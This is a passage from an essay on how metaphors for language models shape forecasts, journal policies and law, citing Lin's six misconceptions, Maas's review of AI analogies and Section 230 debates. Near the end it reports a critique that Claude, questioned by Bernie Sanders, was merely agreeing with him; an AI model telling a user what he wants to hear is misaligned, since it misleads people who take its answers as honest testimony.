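If deflationary images made people complacent, one might expect them to underestimate the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

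No evidence links this finding to metaphors. The experts may have extrapolated from slower years or expected obstacles that did not appear, and some may discount benchmarks for the good reasons given earlier. To test for a link, the institute would have to ask forecasters which descriptions of language models they accept and check whether those who favour "autocomplete" make lower forecasts than others with similar expertise.

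### Six misconceptions and one policy sentence

Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, examines what happens when people turn metaphors like these into general theories of what language models are. He identifies six misconceptions and traces each to a distinction that people overlook. Two of the six come in opposite versions, one exaggerated and one dismissive.

| Misconception | Distinction it overlooks |
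|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete or parrots | What a model is trained to do, and what the finished product can do |
| Models produce the average of the internet | The probabilities a model has learned, and one reply drawn from them |
| Models only memorize their training data | Memory in the parameters, in the current input, and in outside records |
| Chatbots remember everything about a user, or nothing | The same three kinds of memory |
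| Post-training is a removable filter on a neutral model | What training changes in the parameters, and what a separate filter blocks |
| Models think like people, or understand nothing | Competence at tasks, and being an agent with beliefs and wishes |

In Lin's scheme, the first and fifth rows share a distinction, so there are four distinctions in all. His example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In the official app, a filter interrupts replies about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Removing the filter doesn't remove all the censorship, because some of it is in the model's parameters. Because these parameters are public, other developers have retrained the model to answer such questions.

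Two medical trials show why it matters to distinguish a model from a finished product. In 2024, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with ordinary resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than those with ordinary resources. In a later trial, doctors and an AI system assessed each case independently before the system combined their views. Doctors were then 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% with ordinary resources. A single claim about what "AI" does for diagnosis would be wrong for at least one of these arrangements.

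Lin applies the scheme to publishers' rules on the use of AI. The Association for Psychological Science, for example, warns authors that language models "can generate content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that the warning treats skill with language as the opposite of scientific reliability and overlooks how much depends on the system and its settings.

If a psychologist asks a chatbot without web access for ten studies on sleep and memory, it may invent some of them. Another psychologist might use a system that searches a database, quotes the relevant passages and links to each paper. Both would be using a language model, but the second could check every claim in an hour. Lin would have the publisher ask which tools and settings produced the text and how the author checked it against primary sources. A rule based on his question might read: "Authors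 who use a language model must name the system and its tools, and must check every claim and reference against the original source."

This is a better rule because an author can follow it and an editor can enforce it. But Lin is a little unfair to the original sentence, which is only a warning that models "can" produce such content. That warning is sensible and true of both systems. His criticism works better against a statement in the policies of both the APS and the publisher SAGE that language models can't replicate human creative and critical thinking. That statement is a sweeping claim about the mind, and an author can't learn from it what to do.

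Better wording may also have little effect. Lin cites an analysis that found about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, yet AI-assisted writing was no less common in those journals than in the others.

### Metaphors in law

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI) covers 55 analogies for AI and describes five stages at which an analogy can influence policy. It can affect what engineers build, which effects researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, what remedies policymakers consider, and how legislators and courts treat the result. For example, the American military's habit of calling the internet "cyberspace" made it a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The example suggests that metaphors can influence policy, but it is hard to know whether the military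 would have acted differently if it had used another word.

Maas classes "autocomplete on steroids" and "stochastic parrot" together as pattern-matchers. He thinks they draw policymakers' attention to bias, mimicry, the lack of true understanding and fundamental limits. He lists "agent" separately, as a term that emphasizes incentives and harmful interactions between systems. A legislator who knew only the pattern-matcher description would have little reason to write rules about what a system may do without permission.

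The choice of analogy could matter most in court, where judges often extend existing law to new technology by comparison, as the Munich judges did with JPEG files. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may share some of this protection if courts treat the chatbot like a search engine, but may be liable for what it writes if they decide that it creates its own content (The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*). A company could then argue that its chatbot only repeats other people's words, like a parrot, while someone the chatbot had defamed could reply that it makes things up, like a bullshitter.

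Legislators also have to decide how much weight to give a chatbot's statements as evidence. In March 2026, Sanders released a video in which he questioned Anthropic's Claude about privacy and got alarming answers about corporate surveillance. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) replied that Claude had no secrets to reveal and was just agreeing with him. Anyone can check this by asking the same questions in a tone that favours the industry. If the answers change, the interview is worthless as testimony. Sanders could still be right about surveillance, but he would need company records and witnesses under oath to show it.
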